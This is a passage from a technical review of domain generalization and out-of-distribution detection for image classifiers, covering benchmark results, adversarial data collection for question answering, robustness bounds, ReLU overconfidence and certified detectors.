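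Recent work has found similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) studies classifiers that infer what a person is doing from a phone's sensors. Across all settings, ERM++, a refined form of ordinary training, beat the plain form in 52.9% of runs, with an average difference of 0.0 points. It did 0.8 points worse in one of the two test scenarios and 1.1 points better in the other, so a paper that covered only the second could have reported a gain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation, and extends the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input.

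Large pretrained models have made some of the older benchmarks much easier. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on the features of a mid-sized CLIP model averaged 96.7% accuracy on PACS. A method that also used a description of each picture's style, such as "a pencil sketch", reached 96.8%. With accuracy already this high, a generator of synthetic examples could improve results on PACS only slightly.

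Sketches are also a doubtful example of an unseen shift for CLIP, because its training images came from the web and probably included many of them. The same doubt applies to generators built on diffusion models, as it did to Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' gain on ImageNet-R.

### Detectors with and without training outliers

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 OOD detection methods and divided the test outliers into near and far sets. Near outliers for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show single objects. The far outliers are digits, textures and scenes. The table below gives average AUROC over three training runs for some of the methods.

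OpenGAN trains a GAN on a classifier's features and uses the discriminator as the detector. RMDS compares an input's distance to the nearest class with its distance to the training data as a whole. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
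| Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| RMDS | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| OpenGAN | 53.7% | 54.6% | 66.0% | 67.9% | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| VOS (artificial outliers) | 87.7% | 90.8% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Outlier exposure (real outliers) | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

Outlier exposure clearly helped with near outliers on the two CIFAR sets, but on ImageNet-200 it gained only 1.5 points over the softmax baseline and did slightly worse than the baseline on far outliers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers. The training outliers for the CIFAR networks came from ImageNet, as did TinyImageNet, one of the near test sets. The large gain on CIFAR-100 is therefore partly due to this shared source, although the classes differ.

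The results for artificial outliers are less encouraging. VOS came within 0.2 points of an ordinary network's energy score on every near set and within 1.6 points on every far set. OpenGAN was barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10, and its far AUROC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. Neither method trains a generator to maximise a classifier's loss, so the benchmark does not test that objective. It does show that gains from artificial outliers can shrink in an independent test.

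On the full ImageNet-1K, the best results came from scores computed on a trained classifier. ASH, which removes many of a network's internal signals before scoring, had an AUROC of 78.2% on near outliers and 95.7% on far ones. The benchmark includes no outlier training at this scale because Zhang and colleagues could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the test classes. A generator could supply them, but experimenters would still need to check that none of its examples belonged to the test classes.

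Ordinary augmentation helped at this scale too. AugMix blends several altered copies of each training image, without using any model's loss to choose the alterations. It raised the near AUROC of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%.

The labels "near" and "far" are not used consistently. For CIFAR, they depend on what the images show. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier sets by how hard existing detectors found them, which partly explains the lower scores on near outliers. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near outliers, while OpenOOD v1.5 lists both as far. A claimed gain on near outliers therefore means little unless the paper names the sets.

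Another part of the benchmark adds familiar objects with covariate shift, which the detector should accept. These include corrupted images, images in other styles, and photographs from a new collection of the same classes. Adding them lowered the softmax baseline's near AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 60.8%, which suggests that the detector often treats a new style as a new object. AugMix also helped here, raising near AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% with the best detection score. This test suits the combined method because a generator that produces labelled drawings and unlabelled trucks should improve both parts of the task.

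Large pretrained models can also improve outlier detection. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same type in every detection test. CLIP, used without further training, was much better on far outliers but had no clear advantage on near ones.

Later work still uses this benchmark, including *BootOOD* and the comparison of training losses by Genç and colleagues. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds medical and industrial image benchmarks, because most detectors were developed and tuned on natural photographs. It tunes the methods separately for each benchmark, using validation outliers where the benchmark provides them. This makes the comparison fairer, but assumes engineers have some outliers from each new field before choosing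 a detector.

### Text written to fool a model

Some of the best-controlled evidence on hard training examples comes from studies of text. In adversarial data collection, people replace the loss-maximising generator by writing examples that a model gets wrong. Other people can then check the labels, which avoids many false labels. The two main studies, both from 2021, used language models that are small by current standards.

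*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups, which all wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled a BERT model, another for each that fooled an ELECTRA model, and the third worked without a model. The researchers built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions for each passage. One set contained only questions that had fooled the model, another a random sample of questions from the same group of writers, and another questions from the group without a model.

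The table gives results for BERT after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. The score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same group | Trained on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written earlier to fool BERT | 14.6% | 16.4% | 14.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 23.5% | 30.3% | 35.1% |
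| HotpotQA | 27.2% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| SQuAD | 42.6% | 51.9% | 56.4% |
| TriviaQA | 16.1% | 24.7% | 28.6% |

Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial questions. The effect was larger for RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. RoBERTa scored 21.9% on questions written to fool it after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on standard questions. But on nine of 12 test sets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on standard questions than on adversarial ones.

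Training on the random sample usually worked better than training on the questions that had fooled the model, even though both came from people trying to fool it. Selecting only examples with high loss therefore usually made training worse, and a loss-maximising generator might have the same problem. One likely reason is that the selection distorted the mix of questions. In held-out sets of equal size, 148 standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 that had fooled BERT. The model was probably good at dates, so writers had little reason to ask about them.

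Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether repeating the process would help. The model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Writers produced 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds, either without a model, while trying to fool one fixed model, or while trying to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. At least three other people checked each label. The test set was about 1,000 sentences that researchers wrote without a model.

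Standard sentences gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, training on sentences written against the updated model led to 26% fewer errors than training on standard ones. It also did significantly better than training on sentences written against the fixed model, which suggests that updating the target can help. It did so with fewer usable examples, because the checkers rejected more of the sentences written against the updated model.

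These results do not contradict those of Kaushik and colleagues, who collected adversarial questions only once, because Wallace and colleagues also found no advantage early on. Their test was fair in that nobody wrote it to fool a model, but its sentences concerned the same ten paragraphs as the training sentences, so it did not involve new subjects or sources. It is unknown whether many rounds would have helped on the 12 question sets.

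### An experiment that would isolate the generator

None of these comparisons changes only the generator's objective. An experiment could change only that objective by comparing the following versions of the combined method, which all train the same final classifier.

| Version | Source of the extra images | Target models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Standard augmentation | None |
| Random generation | The generator, without a loss term | None |
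| One target | The generator, trained to raise the loss | One network |
| Similar targets | The generator, trained to raise the loss | Four networks of one architecture, trained separately |
| Varied targets | The generator, trained to raise the loss | Four networks of different architectures |

All versions with a generator would use the same generator design, output constraints and labelling rule. Comparing random generation with generation against one target model would then show the effect of maximising the loss. Comparing targets that have similar architectures with targets that have different ones would separate the benefit of varied architectures from that of using more networks. The final classifier's architecture should differ from those of the targets, because Yeo and colleagues found that images that are hard for one architecture may not help another.

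The methods compared must also use equal compute. If guidance by the loss slows generation as much as Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' entropy guidance did, 100,000 guided images should be compared with 182,000 random ones. The compute budget must include training the target models. Engineers who have trained four target models could average their predictions at test time, so this ensemble should be another baseline.

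The experimenters would publish the list of test shifts before training anything. For a classifier, the list could include drawings, corrupted images and familiar animals in new surroundings. For a detector, it could include near and far outliers, and shifted images of familiar animals that the detector should accept. The experimenters would choose each version's settings using different shifts from different sources, and give every version the same number of trials. They would then run the final test once. If the generator is a diffusion model, they should also search its training data for the test images and for other images in the same styles.

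People would need to check the labels on a random sample of generated images from each version, without knowing which version produced each image. If the loss-maximising generator did worse only because a tenth of its images labelled "dog" showed cats, it would need a better constraint, not a different objective. The check would also show whether targeting several models produces more false labels, as using the minimum loss or the averaged probabilities might.

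Finally, the experimenters would rerun every version from scratch, including the training of the targets and the generator. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two versions' mean accuracies has a standard error of about 0.41 points with three runs each and 0.22 with ten. A gain of one point, about the size of many differences in this field, would be hard to distinguish from chance with three runs but clear with ten.

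## What can and cannot be proved about unseen shifts

Even a well-controlled experiment tests only the shifts that the experimenters included. A mathematical guarantee could cover others, but it needs an assumption that links them to the training data. Guarantees for classifiers commonly assume that the new distribution is close to the old one, while those for detectors may assume that outliers lie at least a certain distance from the known classes.

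### A bound for nearby distributions

The method of Volpi and colleagues comes with a bound that follows almost directly from the definition of the robust surrogate loss $\phi_\gamma$. The surrogate loss of a training example $(x_0, y_0)$ is the highest value of "loss minus penalty" that any altered version of it can reach. For every other example $(x, y)$, therefore,

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) \le \phi_\gamma(\theta; x_0, y_0) + \gamma\, c\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)$$

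Let $P$ be a new distribution, such as drawings of the three animals. We pair the drawings with training photographs, average both sides over all pairs, and choose the pairing with the lowest average cost. That cost is the distance $D(P, P_0)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; x, y)\big] + \gamma\, D(P, P_0)$$

Suppose the average surrogate loss is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 2. If the drawings are at distance 0.1 from the photographs, the average loss on the drawings is at most 0.5. At distance 2, the bound is 4.3, which is useless because a classifier that gives three classes equal probability has a loss of only 1.10.

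Even the bound of 0.5 on the average loss guarantees little about accuracy. When a model misclassifies an image, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.5 therefore ensures only that the error rate is at most 72%, which is higher than the 67% error rate of random guessing among three equally common classes.

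The bound holds for every $\gamma$, so engineers can compute it for several values and keep the lowest result. For example, if the average surrogate loss is 1.2 with $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound at distance 2 falls from 4.3 to 2.2. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) states that if the loss and the cost are continuous, the lowest value over all $\gamma$ equals the true worst case at that distance. A tighter bound would then require knowing more about the shift than its distance.

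### Where the assumptions fail

The bound requires the exact maximum for each training example. If a search finds an average surrogate loss of 0.3 when the true value is 0.9, the bound at distance 0.1 comes out as 0.5 instead of the correct 1.1. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Sinha and colleagues use smooth units instead of ReLUs and a large enough penalty weight $\gamma$, so that the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. In their experiment with handwritten digits, this condition held for 98% of the training images, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. But a large $\gamma$ allows only small changes to the training examples. For larger changes, they call their method a heuristic, and it did worse than other forms of adversarial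 training against strong attacks.

A trained generator is further from the exact maximum, because it can only produce images within its own range. For a generator that turns each training image $x_0$ into $G(x_0)$ and keeps the label,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\ell(\theta; G(x_0), y_0) - \gamma\, c\big((G(x_0), y_0), (x_0, y_0)\big)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; x_0, y_0)\big]$$

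The generator thus gives a lower bound on the surrogate loss, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Any correctly labelled images it finds with a high loss show that the classifier fails on them, but if it finds none, the classifier may be robust or the generator may have searched badly.

The labels also restrict which shifts the bound covers. The distance between two examples with different labels is infinite, so a truck, which has none of the three labels, is infinitely far from the training data. A change in class proportions also makes the distance infinite. Suppose a third of the training photographs show dogs but half of the drawings do. Every way of pairing drawings with photographs then matches some drawings of dogs with photographs of cats or horses, so the bound gives no guarantee, even if the classifier labels every drawing correctly.

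The distance must also stay the same, but Volpi and colleagues measure it in the classifier's own features, which change during training. A shift that was close under the old weights may be far away under the new ones. Nobody knows the distance to an unseen shift. An engineer could estimate it from labelled drawings, but could then measure the classifier's loss on those drawings directly.

The bound concerns the average over the training distribution, but engineers have only a finite sample. To account for this, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples and grows with the complexity of the network. The theorem also requires a loss with an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks. Sinha and colleagues warn that the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left out the error term when they plotted the certificate against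 the measured worst-case loss.

The combined method's generator raises the losses of the target models, but the bound depends on the surrogate loss of the final classifier. If the final classifier is not one of the targets, even a perfect search against them provides no bound for it.

### Confidence far from the training data

In symbols, the theorem of Hein and colleagues on overconfident ReLU networks is that, for almost every input $x$,

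$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k\, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) on each. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ therefore crosses a finite number of regions and then stays in the last one. There, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the logit with the highest rate eventually becomes the largest.

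Suppose the logits in the last region are $0.5\alpha$ for dog, $0.2\alpha + 1$ for cat and 0 for horse. At $\alpha = 1$, the network predicts "cat" with 56% confidence. At $\alpha = 10$, it predicts "dog" with 88% confidence, and at $\alpha = 30$ with more than 99.9%. The result fails only if the logits of two classes tie for the highest growth rate. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region, so a tie is possible only in exceptional directions.

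Training on generated outliers does not remove this problem, because the theorem holds for any weights that meet its condition. Rescaling the logits by a constant does not help either, because a larger $\alpha$ offsets the rescaling.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying random noise images by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. Most of the resulting pixel values were outside the valid range, so the researchers also moved them back into it and counted how many images still had a confidence above 95%. The table compares ordinary networks with those trained to be unsure about altered noise.

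| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, trained on noise | Overconfident valid images, ordinary | Overconfident valid images, trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Although the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, the method in its proof produced valid images that made ordinary networks overconfident almost every time. Training on noise reduced this overconfidence within the valid range, but the network trained on house numbers was still overconfident about half of the images.

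Some other classifiers do become unsure far from the data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example adds to the logits by an amount that falls rapidly with distance:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\kappa \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Far from every training example $x_l$, all the logits are close to zero and the prediction is nearly uniform. Hein and colleagues calculate the distance needed. With three classes, $\kappa = 1$ and weights $a_{kl}$ that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every probability lies between 0.23 and 0.43 once the nearest training example is about 1.9 units away. They call a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

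### Outliers at the edge of the data

Vernekar and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' assumption that uncertainty at the edge of the data spreads outwards. They used two-dimensional data so that they could inspect the whole input space. They drew two classes from round Gaussian distributions centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and counted any point more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD. The classifier was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 500 units each.

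They first trained it with the confidence loss on outliers close to the clouds. They then tested it on outliers spread evenly over a square 100 units wide. The classifier was highly confident about many points far from the clouds. When they put the same training outliers in a reject class, the network correctly rejected the distant points. When the training outliers covered the whole square, both versions worked. (The paper presents these results as plots, without error rates.)

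A one-dimensional example shows why the reject class may help. Suppose the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat" by 6 at the centre of the dog data and by 0 at the edge, three units away, where the outliers have uniform targets. If the gap keeps changing at the same rate, it reaches −6 three units further out, and the network is 99.8% confident of "cat". For the network to stay unsure, the gap must stop changing exactly at the edge. With a reject class, the change can continue. If the "reject" logit is 6 below the "dog" logit at the centre and 6 above it at the edge, it is 18 above it three units further out.

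The theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies to a network with a reject class, but rising confidence far from the training data is harmless if the network predicts "reject" there. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this in every direction. Lee and colleagues had tried a reject class and found that it did worse, perhaps because their generated outliers did not follow the edge of the training data closely enough.

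Vernekar and colleagues make the same criticism of Sricharan and Srivastava's method, but they did not run it. A loss-maximising generator searches for confident mistakes and could find the distant regions that a cooperative generator misses. Without a reject class, though, the search could continue forever in an unbounded space, because the classifier would still be confident about points further out.

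The reject class needs outliers on every side of the data, but when Vernekar and colleagues trained the GAN on these clouds, its points covered only part of the edge, even after much tuning, and lacked variety. The objective rewards the generator for producing points where the classifier is unsure, and the generator can do this along one part of the edge without covering the rest.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) found the same incomplete coverage in three dimensions, with two classes on opposite parts of a sphere. The researchers then replaced the GAN with outliers made from training images. Their method assumes that real images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. An outlier can therefore lie just off this surface, like a digit with an unusual background, or on it but beyond the known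 examples, like a strangely shaped digit.

A variational autoencoder, which can also produce new images, generates both kinds of outlier. For the first kind, the program moves a training image a short distance at right angles to the surface. For the second, it picks compressed codes on a shell that encloses about 95% of the training data and turns them into images. All the outliers go into a reject class.

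The same paper calculates how large the edge is. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels and the autoencoder compresses it to 8 numbers, so 776 independent directions lead off the surface. One step each way along every direction would produce 1,552 outliers per image, or about 93 million for MNIST's 60,000 training images, and would still miss all the combinations of directions. Vernekar and colleagues found that far fewer outliers were enough for good results on their test sets, but this empirical finding doesn't guarantee coverage.

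The table gives FPR95 for four of their tests. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing.

| Known data | Outliers | Softmax baseline | GAN of Lee and colleagues | Outliers from the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST, classes 5–9 | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |
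| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

The generated outliers helped greatly in three tests but not in the fourth, where an ordinary classifier did best. Perhaps few of them resembled the unfamiliar digits in that test, which are made of the same strokes as familiar ones.

### When detection can be learned

An algorithm trained only on in-distribution examples has to produce a detector for outliers without any information about them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when this is possible. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, for every combination of in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data in a specified set.

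Out-of-distribution detection is provably not learnable if the set of possible distributions includes every combination of in-distribution data and outliers, because the two may overlap. Suppose brown dogs make up 10% of the training photographs, and half of all test images will be outliers. Those outliers could be trucks, or they could be a wild species that looks exactly like a brown dog.

In the first future, the best detector accepts brown dogs and makes no errors. In the second, the best detector rejects them and is wrong on 5% of all test images, while a detector that accepts them is wrong on 50%. The training photographs are the same in both futures, so they cannot show which detector to choose. Whichever detector the algorithm chooses, its error in one of the futures is at least 5 percentage points above the lowest possible, however many training photographs it has.

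This result also applies to a loss-maximising generator. If the target models, the generator and the final detector all learn from the same in-distribution photographs, the whole procedure is still an algorithm that turns photographs into a detector. The generated outliers come from those photographs and random noise, so they contain no information about which outliers will appear later. A diffusion model trained on web images adds outside information, but this helps only if the web images are related to the later outliers.

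Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital images technically meet this condition. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which gives about $10^{7398}$ possible images. But learnability only means that the error approaches its lowest value as the number of training examples grows, and with this many possible images, that could require far more examples than anyone could collect. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

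Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition. They let the number of examples needed for a given accuracy depend on the distribution, rather than requiring one limit that holds for every distribution in the set. The table gives their results for inputs described by continuous numbers. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

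| What is known about the data | Learnable if the number of examples may vary | Learnable with one limit for all distributions |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ between known data and outliers | Yes | Yes, if the known data lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| No overlap, and the known data fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
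| The same, and the known data have a density | Yes | No |

When there is a gap, a simple detector can accept an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example and reject it otherwise. It never accepts an outlier, because outliers are more than $\tau$ away from known data. It may reject an unusual dog, but less often as the training examples fill in the region of known data.

The algorithm has to know $\tau$, and it may need an enormous number of examples. If we cut a line into ten pieces, we need 10 examples to put one in each piece. A square with each side cut into ten needs 100, and a cube of 3,072 dimensions needs $10^{3072}$. Real images occupy a much smaller part of the space, which may be why practical detectors do better than this calculation suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri also suspect that real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the general theorems do not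 assume.

There may also be a gap between the outliers and the known classes in a network's features, even when there is none in the pixels. But this helps only if the features separate the two, and the features of Li and colleagues' network barely separated dogs from cats.

Another kind of guarantee starts from the detector's scores. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies detectors that score an image by its similarity to descriptions of the known classes. If the average score is at least $\eta$ higher for known images than for outliers, then

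$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\eta^2}{\eta^2 + \nu}$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the difference between the score of a random known image and that of a random outlier. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\nu$ is 0.0025, AUROC is at least 80%. If we know only that $\nu$ cannot exceed 2, which is always true for these scores, the guarantee falls to 0.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The bound therefore needs both the gap and the variance for the outliers in question, and nobody can measure either for outliers that have not yet appeared.

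Classifiers under covariate shift face a similar limit. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) cites proofs that no algorithm can guarantee good performance on a test distribution that has no relation to the training distribution. It offers a sufficient condition for generalisation that does not rely on several training environments. It also describes an earlier condition, under which a classifier generalises if the available models cannot easily tell the training and test distributions apart. Two distributions can badly violate this earlier condition even when generalising seems easy. For example, a network can tell drawings from photographs almost perfectly, but a classifier that relies on shape can still recognise the dogs in both.

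*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) proves that a classifier's error on test data stays close to its training error if a particular shift detector cannot distinguish the processed test data from the processed training data. But this detector takes the classifier's losses as input, so a network that memorises its training labels can hide a shift within the training data by reducing every loss to zero. The paper describes the detector's practical use as limited.

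### Detectors with certificates

Some detectors come with a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the classifier's confidence for a specified set of inputs. Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, build uncertainty into the prediction itself:

$$p(y \mid x) = w(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - w(x)}{K}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is an ordinary classifier's prediction and $w(x)$ is the estimated probability that the input is in-distribution. If $w(x)$ is 0.01 and there are three classes, the confidence cannot exceed 0.34, whatever the classifier predicts. The estimate comes from two density models, one fitted to known data and one to outliers, and is designed to approach zero far from the training data. The certificate also covers whole neighbourhoods of inputs. The certificate works well for noise and other distant inputs,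 but a photograph of a truck may have a high density under a simple model fitted to photographs of animals.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) proves limits on a network's confidence in small neighbourhoods around individual outliers. Its detector is also called GOOD. For a given image, the program assumes that each pixel value can change by a small amount and calculates the resulting range for every unit in the network. For example, if a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.49 and 0.51 and $b$ between 0.19 and 0.21, its output lies between 0.77 and 0.83. Repeating this for every layer gives the limit on the final confidence. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so engineers have to train the network to keep them narrow.

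Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, say this approach is hard to train and significantly limits accuracy. They use a certified network only to compute $w(x)$ and classify with an ordinary network, which keeps accuracy high. Hein and colleagues had proved that standard ReLU networks grow more confident far from the data, and the paper also changes the architecture to prevent this.

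These certificates could complement a generator. If a generated image of a truck has a certified confidence of at most 0.4, no small change to its pixels can raise the confidence above that. But the certificate does not cover a photograph of the truck from another angle, because a new angle changes many pixels by a large amount. Engineers can compute a new limit once they have that photograph, but they cannot know in advance that the limit will be low.

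### What more target models can add

A generator that targets several architectures can find failures that it would not find with a single model. A strange texture may mislead one network but not another, and a generator that targets both gets a signal from the one that is misled. Adding architectures therefore widens the search, except for errors that all the models share. The search is still limited to images the generator can produce.

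Suppose a generator can change colours, textures and backgrounds but cannot produce line drawings. Two classifiers could give identical predictions on everything it can produce, even if one labels every drawing correctly and the other labels every drawing wrongly. Their losses on the generated images would be equal, so training and testing on those images could not distinguish them. Adding more target models changes which images the generator tends to produce, but does not enable it to produce drawings.

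The final classifier's architecture may still make one of these outcomes more likely. For example, a network that relies on shape might recognise drawings without being trained on any. This is a claim about how networks generalise, so it needs to be tested on drawings.

A guarantee is possible if we assume that the generator covers most future inputs. Suppose that a fraction $1 - \delta$ of future inputs are of kinds that the generator produces, and that none of these kinds is more than $B$ times as common in future as among the generated images. If the labels are correct, then

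$$\text{future error rate} \le B \times \text{error rate on generated images} + \delta$$

If the error rate on generated images is 2%, $B$ is 5 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the future error rate is at most 30%. Better training against more target models might reduce the 2% to 1%, which would lower the bound to 25%. The bound cannot go below 20% unless $\delta$ falls, which requires a generator with a wider range. Engineers also cannot measure $B$ or $\delta$ for a shift they have not seen.
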